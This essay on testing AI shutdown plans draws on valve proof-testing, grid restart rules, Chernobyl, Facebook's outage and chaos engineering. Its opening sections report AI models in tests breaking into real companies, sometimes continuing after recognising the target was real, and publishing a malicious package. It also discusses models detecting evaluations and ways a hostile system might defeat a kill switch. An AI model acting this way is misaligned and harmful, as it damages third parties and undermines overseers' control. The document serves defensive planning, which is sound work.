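The model itself took longer to shut down. According to OpenAI's report, by 23 July staff had locked away the weights for that family of models and reported shutting down everything that used it. But the report says all training and use of the main model, and of models derived from it, ended on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found another version that had been running with little traffic. The first report that everything had stopped was therefore wrong by at least six days, even though OpenAI owned the machines and badly wanted to find every copy.

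Staff had missed this last version, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was hiding. A hostile system trying to preserve itself would be much harder to find, so a company that can't quickly list the copies of its own models isn't ready to look for hidden ones. OpenAI could measure its progress with a harmless exercise in which one team starts a few little-used versions of an old model around the company and another team has to find and stop them all.

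The shutdown also disrupted OpenAI's training, although its customers kept their service. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, while Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents and one at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026). At the end of August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. A short drill would cause much less delay, which is a good argument for holding one.

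### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its AI model, could have reached the internet, and identified six that had led to break-ins at three organisations. The runs took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that helps test AI models. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about how Irregular had set it up.

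Anthropic acted quickly once the review began. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, before it knew exactly what had happened, and identified all three incidents the next day. Notifying the organisations took another three days, over a weekend. OpenAI staff had been less cautious on 27 June, but Anthropic had the advantage of having just read about OpenAI's experience.

The weak step was detection. The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Nor did Anthropic or Irregular intervene during any of the six runs:

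- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, but continued.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's own security software removed it after about an hour.
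- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The episode is better evidence about the people and systems around the models. In the last case, the safeguard that worked was the model's own decision to stop, which an emergency plan should not rely on.

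Incidents this rare are also easy to miss in a short trial. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a trial of 100 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a break-in. The risk probably varied widely between tests, but a company could easily have concluded from a few dozen uneventful runs that its environment was safe.

### Keeping a live model inside a drill

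The July incidents began as safety tests, and a drill that uses a live model could also cause an incident. Engineers in other industries have caused accidents while testing safety equipment too. An added difficulty with AI is that the model can search for a way out during the exercise.

The usual safeguards make an exercise much safer. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that accompany its public products. A team practising how to raise an alarm and stop a model should therefore keep these protections on. Testing whether containment would hold against the model at its most dangerous means removing some of them, so that kind of exercise needs stronger barriers around it.

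Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been relying largely on one barrier, the way the test environment was set up. It now asks outside testers to take several precautions that would also suit a shutdown drill:

- Before the exercise, let the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
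- Check that the task is possible.
- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings.
- Monitor the model throughout, and end the run if it goes outside the permitted limits.

Fairly good evidence supports checking that the task is possible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as the others to appear there. This suggests that a drill should give the model an acceptable way to give up, though it doesn't show that impossibility alone caused the trouble, since some of these tasks may have been possible but very hard.

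Anthropic's own incidents support the advice about instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and can lead the model to conclude that the real systems it finds must be part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even then.

Monitoring and an automatic stop are the most useful precautions because they don't depend on the designers foreseeing how the model would escape. But they make the drill less like an emergency in which monitoring has failed, so the organisers could hide the safety monitor's alerts from the team they are testing and keep a separate team ready to end the exercise.

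### When the model suspects a test

A drill that stays within its boundaries may still give misleading results if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Such suspicion is now common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

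The figure means that ordinary tests provide little evidence about whether the model would behave differently if it didn't suspect a test. Suppose a company ran 100 shutdown drills and the model suspected a test in 96 of them. Only the other four would show what it did without that suspicion. Even if the model resisted shutdown in one in five such cases, there would be a 41% chance that the company saw no resistance in those four drills.

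In the Anthropic incidents, Claude made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it correctly gave the year as 2026. A model that has seen many tests might similarly dismiss a real emergency as another exercise and ignore an instruction it would otherwise have followed.

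Telling a model that its target is real may not stop it from attacking. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A model's answers about an emergency are therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour in one.

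Making the exercise more realistic might make the model less suspicious, but it also removes some of the cues that keep the model's actions inside the exercise. In Anthropic's tests, for example, one of the fictional companies had the same name as a real one. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

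Much of an emergency plan doesn't depend on whether the model can tell a test from a real incident. Staff can practise on logs from the July incidents, with the names and details changed so they don't recognise the case. Engineers can run a harmless program in place of the model and check that the shutdown command stops it on every machine. The program can't detect the test or escape, so a failure would point to a fault in the shutdown mechanism or in how people used it. This exercise wouldn't show whether a capable model could disable the mechanism before anyone used it.

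## Partial tests of industrial shutdown valves and power-grid restart plans

A refinery can't rehearse its emergency shutdown very often either. Its emergency shutdown valves stand open for months or years but must close quickly if something goes wrong. Closing one to test it may mean stopping the whole plant. This is expensive, and Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that shutting a plant down and restarting it adds some danger. Engineers therefore test part of the valve's movement while the plant keeps running.

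### How a partial-stroke test works

*An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025) describes a common type of emergency valve. An electrical signal holds a small solenoid valve open, which lets compressed air into a cylinder. The air pressure holds the main valve open against a spring. When the signal stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the main valve. The design is fail-safe because a loss of electricity or air also closes the valve.

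In a partial-stroke test, an operator moves the valve 5% to 20% of the way towards its closed position, then reopens it. This shows that the valve isn't stuck without disturbing the flow much. In one simple version, the operator holds down a switch that cuts the signal, watches the valve start to move and lets go. If the operator holds the switch for too long, or the solenoid valve fails to reset, the main valve may close completely and shut down the plant. Some plants use a mechanical stop to prevent this, but then the valve can't close if a real emergency happens during the test.

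A partial test is good at finding a stuck valve, but it can't show whether the valve would travel the rest of the way or whether its seat (the surface it seals against) would leak. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, a partial test scores 100% for revealing a valve that won't start moving, 70% for one that closes too slowly, and zero for one that stops partway or leaks.

A small leak may not matter because, according to Kriescher, slowing the flow is often enough to prevent an accident. How useful a partial test is therefore depends on what the valve has to do in an emergency.

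Even a full test is rarely perfect. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a perfect test would have to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency and reveal every hidden fault without causing new ones, and any repair would have to leave the equipment as good as new. A full test carried out after the plant has stopped doesn't meet the first requirement, because it doesn't show whether the valve can close under normal operating conditions.

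### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety mechanism fails when it is needed. A valve with a PFD of 0.04 would fail in about one emergency in 25.

Suppose a valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of *λ* a year. These faults would stop the valve from working but give no sign until somebody tests it. If engineers test the valve fully every *T* years, a fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The valve is therefore out of action about *λT*/2 of the time, which is also the chance that it is out of action when an emergency happens.

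Now suppose engineers add a partial test every *t* years, and that it can reveal a share *c* of the hidden faults. Those faults stay hidden for half of the short interval on average, while the rest stay hidden for half of the long one:

PFD ≈ *c*·*λ*·*t*/2 + (1 − *c*)·*λ*·*T*/2

The approximation is accurate only when *λT* is well below 1.

A valve with a fault rate of 0.02 a year and a full test every four years has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02 × 4/2, or 0.04, without partial tests. Monthly partial tests that can reveal 60% of the faults reduce this to about 0.0165, or one failure in about 60 emergencies. Faults that stay hidden until the next full test account for 0.016 of that, and faults the partial tests can reveal account for the other 0.0005.

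The table shows what happens if engineers test more often. In the last column, each partial test is assumed to use a mechanical stop, which leaves the valve unable to close for half an hour.

| Partial tests | PFD from faults they can reveal | PFD from all other faults | Total PFD | Total PFD with a half-hour stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Monthly | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.0165 | 0.0172 |
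| Weekly | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0161 | 0.0191 |
| Daily | Under 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0160 | 0.0368 |

Testing daily instead of monthly adds almost nothing at best. With the mechanical stop, daily testing removes most of the benefit, because the valve cannot close about 2% of the time.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* illustrates the same point with an invented valve. Partial tests every three months cut the valve's probability of failure on demand from 0.032 to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because some parts of the valve would still be tested only every four years.

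Other changes help much more. In the example above, holding the full test every two years instead of every four would lower the PFD to 0.0085. A partial test that revealed 80% of the faults would lower it to about 0.0087.

Plant owners can also save money by adding partial tests and then postponing the full test. With monthly partial tests, the owner in the example could wait nearly ten years between full tests and still have a PFD of 0.04. This is a reasonable trade if the partial test reveals 60% of the faults. If it reveals only 40%, the PFD would be about 0.06, and the plant would be less safe than it was before partial tests were added.

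HSE adds that emergencies should be much rarer than full tests, because the tests are meant to find hidden faults before an emergency exposes them. For example, a valve that gets a full test every four years is poor protection against an emergency that happens every two years.

### How much a partial test can reveal

The fault rate in the example is realistic. Kriescher analysed one company's records and found 27 dangerous failures among 130 valves over about nine years, or about 0.023 per valve per year.

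The share of faults that a partial test can reveal is much less certain. Process Industry Informer's *Partial Stroke Tests* describes a study of industrial plants with automated testing on 9,995 shutdown devices, in which the partial tests turned the valve stem by at least 15 degrees. The article says proof tests typically have 40% to 90% coverage, though 90% is hard to achieve. Figures in *Why Does My Proof Test Coverage Change with Partial Stroke Testing*, from the safety consultancy exida, imply about 44% for one common type of ball valve. Rausand and Lundteigen's example scores give about 58%, after an allowance for errors in the test equipment.

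The estimates of 44% and 58% are weaker evidence than their rough agreement suggests. *A Novel Approach to Estimating Proof Test Coverage for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that published estimates agree only moderately and mostly rest on opinion. In his thesis, Kriescher compared two ways of estimating coverage from experts' figures. The results differed by up to 3% for a full test and up to 22% for a partial one.

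Kriescher had hoped to work from the failures of individual valve parts, but the maintenance records he got from four organisations didn't show which part had failed or why. Most companies also don't test for leaks, so undetected leaks aren't counted among the faults that partial tests miss. This probably makes partial tests look better than they are.

With monthly partial tests, the example valve's PFD would be about 0.024 if the true coverage were 40% and about 0.005 if it were 90%. A reported PFD of 0.0165 therefore depends mainly on the engineer's estimate of coverage, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

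The full test may also miss faults. By exida's figures, a full stroke of its ball valve reveals only 60% of the hidden dangerous faults. The other 40% could stay hidden until someone overhauls the valve or an emergency occurs. If the example valve had exida's coverage figures and an overhaul every 12 years, its PFD would be about 0.055, more than three times the figure that assumed a perfect full test. According to Kriescher, many operators leave test coverage out of their calculations, which makes their valves look more dependable than they are.

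### Checking a plan to restart the grid

A power grid is a harder case, because operators can never hold a full test without blacking out a whole region. After a complete blackout, most large power stations can't start by themselves, since they need electricity to run their own equipment. Operators first start a "blackstart" generator, which needs no outside supply. They use it to energise a path through the network to a larger station, start that station, and gradually reconnect customers.

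Operators instead test individual generators, simulate the rest on computers and train staff. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the compulsory rules in North America. Its *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* covers the companies that run transmission lines and generators, and its *System Restoration Coordination* (2019) covers the regional coordinators above them. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, listed both among its approved standards in a 2025 filing.

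| What the rules require | How often |
|---|---|
| Start each blackstart generator without help from the grid | At least once every three calendar years |
| Verify the restart plan through simulation, testing or analysis of a real event | At least once every five years |
| Train control-room operators in restarting the system | Every year |
| Train the staff who start blackstart generators, and field staff with unusual switching tasks | At least two hours every two calendar years |
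| Hold a restart drill, exercise or simulation in each coordinator's area | Twice a year |
| Invite each transmission and generator operator in the plan to take part in one | At least once every two calendar years |

The rules sensibly combine several methods. A test shows that a generator starts, a simulation checks whether it can supply the equipment it has to start, and a drill gives people practice in working together. Operators must also keep a copy of the plan in their backup control room, and generator owners have 24 hours to report any change that affects the plan.

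The rules are weaker on the links between these parts. A blackstart test should include energising a bus, the heavy conductor that connects a generator to other equipment. If that isn't possible, the tester can confirm the capability another way, such as by checking a relay. Two hours of training every two years is also very little for people who would have to do an unfamiliar job during a blackout, probably while other parts of the plan were failing.

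None of these methods can verify a plan on its own. A simulation contains only what the modellers know about the network, so it can miss a wrongly set relay that a physical test would find. A generator test can't show whether the larger stations would start in the right order. Operators have to hope that one method will catch what another misses.

### A restart service that had passed its test

On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes damaged transmission lines in South Australia, and the whole state lost power. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main eastern grid, had contracts with two power stations to restart the system. AEMO had witnessed both stations pass a test less than six months earlier, but both failed during the blackout, according to its *Integrated Final Report SA Black System 28 September 2016*.

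AEMO's checks were in some ways stricter than NERC's. AEMO required each restart service to be tested at least once a year, and its control-room staff practised restoring a region on a simulator every six months. The 2016 sessions covered South Australia. Before signing the contracts, AEMO had also modelled the restart to confirm that the two services would be good enough.

At Quarantine Power Station, staff were supposed to use a small generator to start a larger one, which would then supply other stations. This had worked in the test on 21 May. During the blackout, the small generator started normally, but a circuit breaker connecting the larger one tripped. Three attempts to close the breaker used up its stored energy, and a field crew would have had to reset it on site.

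The order of switching caused the failure. In the test, staff had connected the two generators before starting the small one, so the voltage on the larger unit's transformers rose gradually. During the blackout, they ran the small generator up to full voltage before connecting the two. The transformers drew a surge of current, which led to a signal that tripped the breaker.

ElectraNet, the company that runs the transmission lines, had written separate procedures for tests and for emergencies. Both had to protect a customer's equipment from abnormal voltages. In the test procedure, staff opened a switch that they can operate only when its power is off. They could do this in a test because they isolated the switchyard again at the end, but it would not have been possible in a real restart. The emergency procedure used circuit breakers instead, which changed the order of the connections. AEMO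 had copies of both procedures, but the people running the tests didn't know that the procedures differed.

More frequent tests would not have found this fault. ElectraNet had used the test procedure for at least two years, and another ten tests would probably have passed too. In the valve formula, the fault would count toward the share that the test can't reveal. An engineer might have found it by comparing the test and emergency procedures, although AEMO describes the difference as subtle. This is a good reason to do a desk study before a physical test, to check that the test will use the emergency procedure.

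The other restart service, at Mintaro Power Station, failed for a different reason. Its emergency diesel generator started automatically but broke down after five seconds, probably because of lightning. A test in calm weather would not have revealed this weakness. The storm that caused the blackout also seems to have disabled the generator, so the two failures were probably not independent.

Tests of a local supply at Port Lincoln were also limited, since they were good evidence that its three generators would start but not that they would keep running. The generators passed test runs the day before the storm and started after the blackout. Nearly six hours later, two of them tripped unexpectedly in the extreme weather, and staff then took the third offline.

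These failures did limited damage because AEMO had begun a second plan alongside the first, bringing in power from neighbouring Victoria. AEMO estimates that the failure at Quarantine delayed permission to restart the main power stations by about an hour. By midnight, seven and a half hours after the blackout, power had been restored to 80% to 90% of the load that could be reconnected.

Quarantine's owner had also offered to use several of its small generators together. This might have worked, but nobody had tested it and the risks were unknown, so AEMO declined to try it during the emergency.

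### Testing part of an AI shutdown

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. An AI service also has parts that engineers can stop separately, so a company could run several kinds of partial test:

- **One server cluster.** Engineers move customers' work elsewhere, send the real shutdown command and check from outside the cluster that every copy of the model has stopped. This would reveal a machine that ignores the command, which is the nearest thing to a stuck valve.
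- **One credential.** The security team revokes a real but unimportant credential and measures how long it takes before every system rejects it.
- **One customer group.** The company cuts off a few volunteers' accounts and checks that everyone else still has service. Anthropic could have used a test like this before it had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

There is a strong case for these tests because they interrupt few people and a company can repeat them whenever its systems change. In the valve example, partial tests removed more than half of the risk without stopping the plant. Even a simple test can show that a plan isn't ready, since a shutdown command that fails on one lightly used cluster is unlikely to work across a worldwide service during an emergency.

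Frequent testing is probably more useful for AI than for valves, because an AI company's software and machines change much faster. But partial tests can't reveal the faults they don't cover, however often they are run. Suppose the changes introduced an average of one hidden fault a year, and monthly partial tests could reveal 60% of these faults. Without a full test, the chance that the shutdown switch had at least one fault the monthly tests couldn't reveal would be about 33% after one year and 70% after three.

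An AI company may never hold a full test, so it has more reason than a refinery to improve the coverage of its partial tests. It could test a different cluster each time until it had tested them all. It could also include the machines it rents from other companies, which a shutdown command is most likely to miss. Even then, stopping 50 clusters one at a time would not show whether the company could stop all 50 at once. The system that sends the commands might become overloaded, or customers' work might move from the stopped clusters to others that engineers were about to stop.

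The Australian failures suggest two further precautions. Engineers should test the actual emergency procedure, and if a step would be unsafe to test, they should write down the difference and check that step another way. They should also keep the cluster off for several hours, because software that automatically restarts failed programs might otherwise bring the model back after they have recorded a pass.

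NERC's rules let operators use real events to verify a restart plan, which suggests a partial substitute for the missing full test. After an outage or a forced withdrawal, an AI company could likewise compare what happened with what its plan had predicted. Anthropic's withdrawal in June tested cutting off customers on a much larger scale than any drill the company would have chosen to hold.

A company should also decide how complete a shutdown needs to be. At a refinery, a valve that leaks a little may still prevent an explosion. If criminals are misusing a model, blocking nearly all of their access might be enough. But an agent trying to copy itself elsewhere may need only one open connection, so a partial test that ignores small gaps in the shutdown would miss the most important fault.

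### A valve doesn't resist being closed

The valve formula works because rust and wear cause faults at a fairly steady rate, whatever the engineers are trying to do, and a partial test covers some of those faults. An AI system trying to keep running could look for the part that nobody tests. Even if a test covered 90% of the ordinary faults, it might cover none of the methods the system would use to defeat the switch.

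A low PFD from partial tests could therefore be misleading. Suppose tests showed that a kill switch had a PFD of 0.0165, but a hostile AI system had a 30% chance of disabling the switch before anyone used it. The shutdown would fail about 31% of the time, and eliminating every ordinary fault would reduce this only to 30%.

Testing a shutdown plan on a running AI system could help the system resist a real shutdown. Revoking one credential, for example, could reveal to a capable model which account engineers use to revoke credentials. Partial-stroke tests of valves don't carry this risk, and a company can avoid it by testing on a cluster that runs a harmless program. The company would still need people to attack the kill switch as a hostile model might, although their failure to defeat it would be weak evidence that a more capable attacker would also fail.

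AI companies could also copy the valve's fail-safe design by having servers stop automatically unless they received a fresh permission every few minutes. To keep running, an AI system would then have to forge the permission or take over the equipment that issues it, because blocking a shutdown command would not help. Engineers could test this by withholding permission from one cluster. The drawback is that a fault in the permission system could stop the whole service when nothing else was wrong, just as a failed solenoid valve can shut down a refinery.

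## Live tests that went wrong at Chernobyl and Facebook

Partial tests miss some faults. Engineers can look for the rest by testing the live system, but that can cause the accident they want to prevent. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff testing a safety feature destroyed a reactor. At Facebook in 2021, a command meant to check network capacity disconnected all of the company's data centres. But Google and Netflix have deliberately broken parts of their live services for years, with limited harm.

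### What the Chernobyl test was for

The Chernobyl plant, about 130 km north of Kyiv, had four Soviet-designed RBMK reactors, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. If the plant lost outside power, it would still need electricity to run the reactor's cooling pumps. The designers planned to get some of that electricity from the turbine generator, which keeps spinning for a while after the steam stops. The test was supposed to prove that a slowing generator could run the pumps for long enough.

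The most useful account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers updated their 1986 report. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission, which said the plant should have carried out this test before Unit 4 began commercial operation. The unit started up in December 1983 without the test. Engineers had tried the arrangement at Unit 3 in 1982, but the generator couldn't supply suitable power for long enough. They modified the equipment and ran more tests in 1984 and 1985, but in April 1986 they were still trying to show that the arrangement worked.

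Unit 4 had therefore relied on an unproven safety feature for more than two years, which was a good reason to test it. However, the plant treated the test as electrical work. Soviet rules didn't require the reactor's designers or the regulator to approve the test, but the commission thought they should have, because it changed the power supply to essential pumps and interfered with protective systems.

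### From a delayed test to a runaway reactor

Operators began reducing the reactor's power early on 25 April. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of Kyiv's power grid then asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor kept running at about half power until 23:10. The emergency cooling stayed off throughout. The IAEA's advisers believed this did not affect the accident, but they saw it as a sign of how lightly the plant's staff treated disabling a safety system.

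At 00:28 on 26 April, while an operator was switching between two automatic control systems, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to about 30. The cause is still unknown. The plan called for a test at 700 megawatts, so the operators tried to raise the output. But xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel and was holding back the chain reaction. To compensate, they pulled out more of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They reached only 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

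The reactor was now highly unstable. Its cooling water was close to boiling, and more steam in an RBMK in this condition meant more power, which produced still more steam. The operators had also raised almost all the control rods out of the core. The plant's rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, and an immediate shutdown if the reserve fell below that. A calculation made after the accident gave a reserve of eight. The operators probably didn't know this during the test. The equipment that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to give a result, and there was no alarm for a low reserve.

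The test began at 01:23:04, when staff shut off the steam to the turbine. For the next 36 seconds, nothing in the readings required anyone to intervene. Then the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason the commission couldn't establish.

The button sent the rods down into the core. Most of them had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when these rods were fully raised, 1.25 metres of water sat below the graphite. As the rods started to move, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the chain reaction there sped up before the absorbing parts could arrive. Alarms signalled a rapid rise in power three seconds after the operator pressed the button, and six seconds later instruments indicated that fuel channels had burst. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way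 in, but they jammed about halfway.

Two workers died that night and another 28 died of acute radiation sickness within a few weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

### The warning from Ignalina

Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods more than two years earlier, in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants about it and proposed that they fully raise no more than 150 of each reactor's rods (Unit 4 had 211) and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core.

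The plants never added this limit to their operating instructions, and the designer didn't correct the rods. According to the IAEA, many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur. The limit might not have prevented the accident, since by the commission's calculation it would still have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods. Redesigning the rods would have been more dependable, and Soviet engineers did so after the accident.

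One of the early warnings came close to describing the test. The RBMK's scientific managers wrote that an emergency shutdown could increase the chain reaction when a reactor had dropped to half power, for example because one turbine was off. A desk study comparing that warning with the test plan would have found good reason to stop the test. But the people doing it would have needed to see the warning, and the operators had not been told how dangerous the fault was.

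### How INSAG-7 changed the blame

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident had resulted from an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisers based their first report, INSAG-1, on this account, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

INSAG-7 withdrew several of the accusations. No rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight main cooling pumps at once. The chief engineer had given permission to disconnect the emergency cooling. The operators had also blocked a system that would have shut down the reactor automatically when the second turbine stopped, but the plant's procedures required this at such low power.

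INSAG-1 said that this automatic shutdown would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 nearly concluded the opposite, because the system would have inserted the same faulty rods and might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. The protection that still worked as designed was probably more important at Chernobyl than the ones people had disabled, which investigators often ask about after an accident.

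The advisers moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of regulation, but they didn't clear the operators. They were most critical of the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. This criticism is fair because the operators knew they were no longer following the plan, even though they didn't know the shutdown button was dangerous.

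Some details are still in dispute. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected INSAG-7's claim that the high flow of cooling water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. The IAEA's advisers accept that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. They argue that this hardly matters, because a shutdown system capable of causing such an accident was unacceptable whether or not it caused this one.

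Cancelling the test would have prevented the accident that night, but the fault would have remained in every RBMK reactor. The commission described how an ordinary automatic power reduction could bring a reactor into a similar state within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down then might have had the same result, even without a test.

### What Facebook had practised

Facebook, now Meta, had been running live tests known as "storm" drills long before its 2021 outage. Engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how the remaining systems coped. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes a system the company built to move users' traffic from failing data centres to healthy ones. The system accounted for dependencies between services and monitored their health as the traffic moved.

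Few organisations test on this scale. But other regions kept running during each drill, and engineers presumably still had a working network they could use to monitor the drill and end it.

### A capacity check that disconnected everything

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began as an accident during routine maintenance, not a drill. According to the company's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), someone issued a command to assess the available capacity of its backbone, the network linking its data centres. The command instead took down all of the backbone's connections. Facebook had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug stopped it from working.

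An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Some of Facebook's smaller sites tell the rest of the internet where to find its servers. If one of these sites can't reach the main data centres, it stops advertising itself, on the assumption that its own connection is faulty. That is sensible when only one site has a problem, but on 4 October all the sites lost contact at once and stopped advertising themselves, so nobody outside could find Facebook's servers, even those still working.

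Engineers couldn't fix the problem remotely because their normal access and their separate backup access were both down. Many of their internal tools for investigating outages also depended on the unavailable address system. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures made it hard to get in and to change the equipment. News reports quoted by Communications of the ACM said that engineers couldn't enter at all, whereas Facebook says only that entry took extra time. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

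The storm drills helped once engineers had repaired the backbone. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. Staff had practised bringing services back gradually, and they did so without another system-wide failure, which is good evidence that the drills had prepared them.

Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, so its drills had not prepared staff to regain control of their systems. The company said afterwards that it would look for ways to simulate this. It also defended its strict physical security, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for a social network, but at an AI company the same security could delay engineers trying to stop a dangerous system that was still running.

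### Why Netflix and Google break their own services

Netflix engineers deliberately cause failures because backup procedures run much less often than normal ones, so it is hard to know whether they work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If that service fails, people should still be able to watch videos.

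To check this, Netflix randomly selects 1% of users and makes the service fail for them, then compares them with another 1% for whom it still works. Each group gets its own small set of servers. Several rules limit the damage:

- All the experiments running at one time can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions.
- A monitoring system counts successful and failed video starts every second, and the experiment stops automatically if customers are suffering too much.
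- Experiments run only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, when engineers are likely to be at work.
- No experiment runs while Netflix is moving traffic out of a troubled region.

If such an experiment went badly and 1% of users lost service for ten minutes, the total loss would equal only a six-second outage for everyone. Facebook's six-hour outage equals 3,600 such failures. Even if only one experiment in a thousand prevented an outage of that length, the experiments would be worthwhile. This assumes that the harm stays within the 1% and that testing on 1% of users can reveal the faults that cause global outages, although it couldn't have revealed the fault behind Facebook's.

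Google runs larger tests through its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, which its engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) recommends starting small, as Google did. Teams first wrote safe tests of their own services, but some of these tests weren't very useful. Google later switched off its main source code storage system, then simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre and disconnecting its California headquarters.

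The earthquake drill exposed problems that a discussion would probably have missed. Other offices were supposed to take over emergency alerts, but the outage also affected the system for redirecting them. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

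For each test, Google requires a review by experts from several teams and a plan for reversing it. A command centre monitors all the tests and can end any of them. Teams can exempt a service that they already know would fail, but Google then counts it as having failed. *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), notes from a workshop on the programme, adds that real emergencies take priority over simulated ones and that tests should not affect outside users. Krishnan admits that the programme has still caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

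### When Google's own tests went wrong

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which staff planned to block access to one test database out of a hundred, to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company couldn't reach important services. Staff ended the test immediately, but their attempt to reverse the change failed because they had never tried the procedure. They restored access within an hour using another method they had already tested. Google now requires teams to test their procedure for reversing the change before any test on this scale.

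A second case, at Google, is closer to an AI shutdown. While testing the software that retires old servers, staff sent two requests to switch off the same small installation. On the second request, the software received an empty list of machines, treated it as meaning all machines, and began erasing disks at every installation of that type in the world. Engineers moved users' traffic to larger sites within an hour but needed three days to restore most of the lost capacity. A test of a shutdown command should therefore check that it stops the right machines and does not affect any others.

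### Which safeguards were missing

The table compares the two disasters with Google's database test, using the four safeguards that matter most in the Google and Netflix programmes.

| Safeguard | Chernobyl, 1986 | Facebook, 2021 | Google's database test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scope | Missing: the test involved a whole working reactor | Missing: one command could reach the entire backbone | Planned, but more services depended on the database than anyone knew |
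| Stop conditions | Ignored or invisible: staff went ahead at the wrong power, and couldn't easily see the rod reserve | Failed: the blocking tool had a bug | Worked: staff stopped when services reported problems |
| A tested way back | Missing: the shutdown button had a known fault | Partial: staff had practised restarting, but not getting in without the network | Missing at first: the reversal failed, but another tested method worked |
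| Staff who can abort | Present, but with no safe way to do it | Present, but locked out of their systems | Present |

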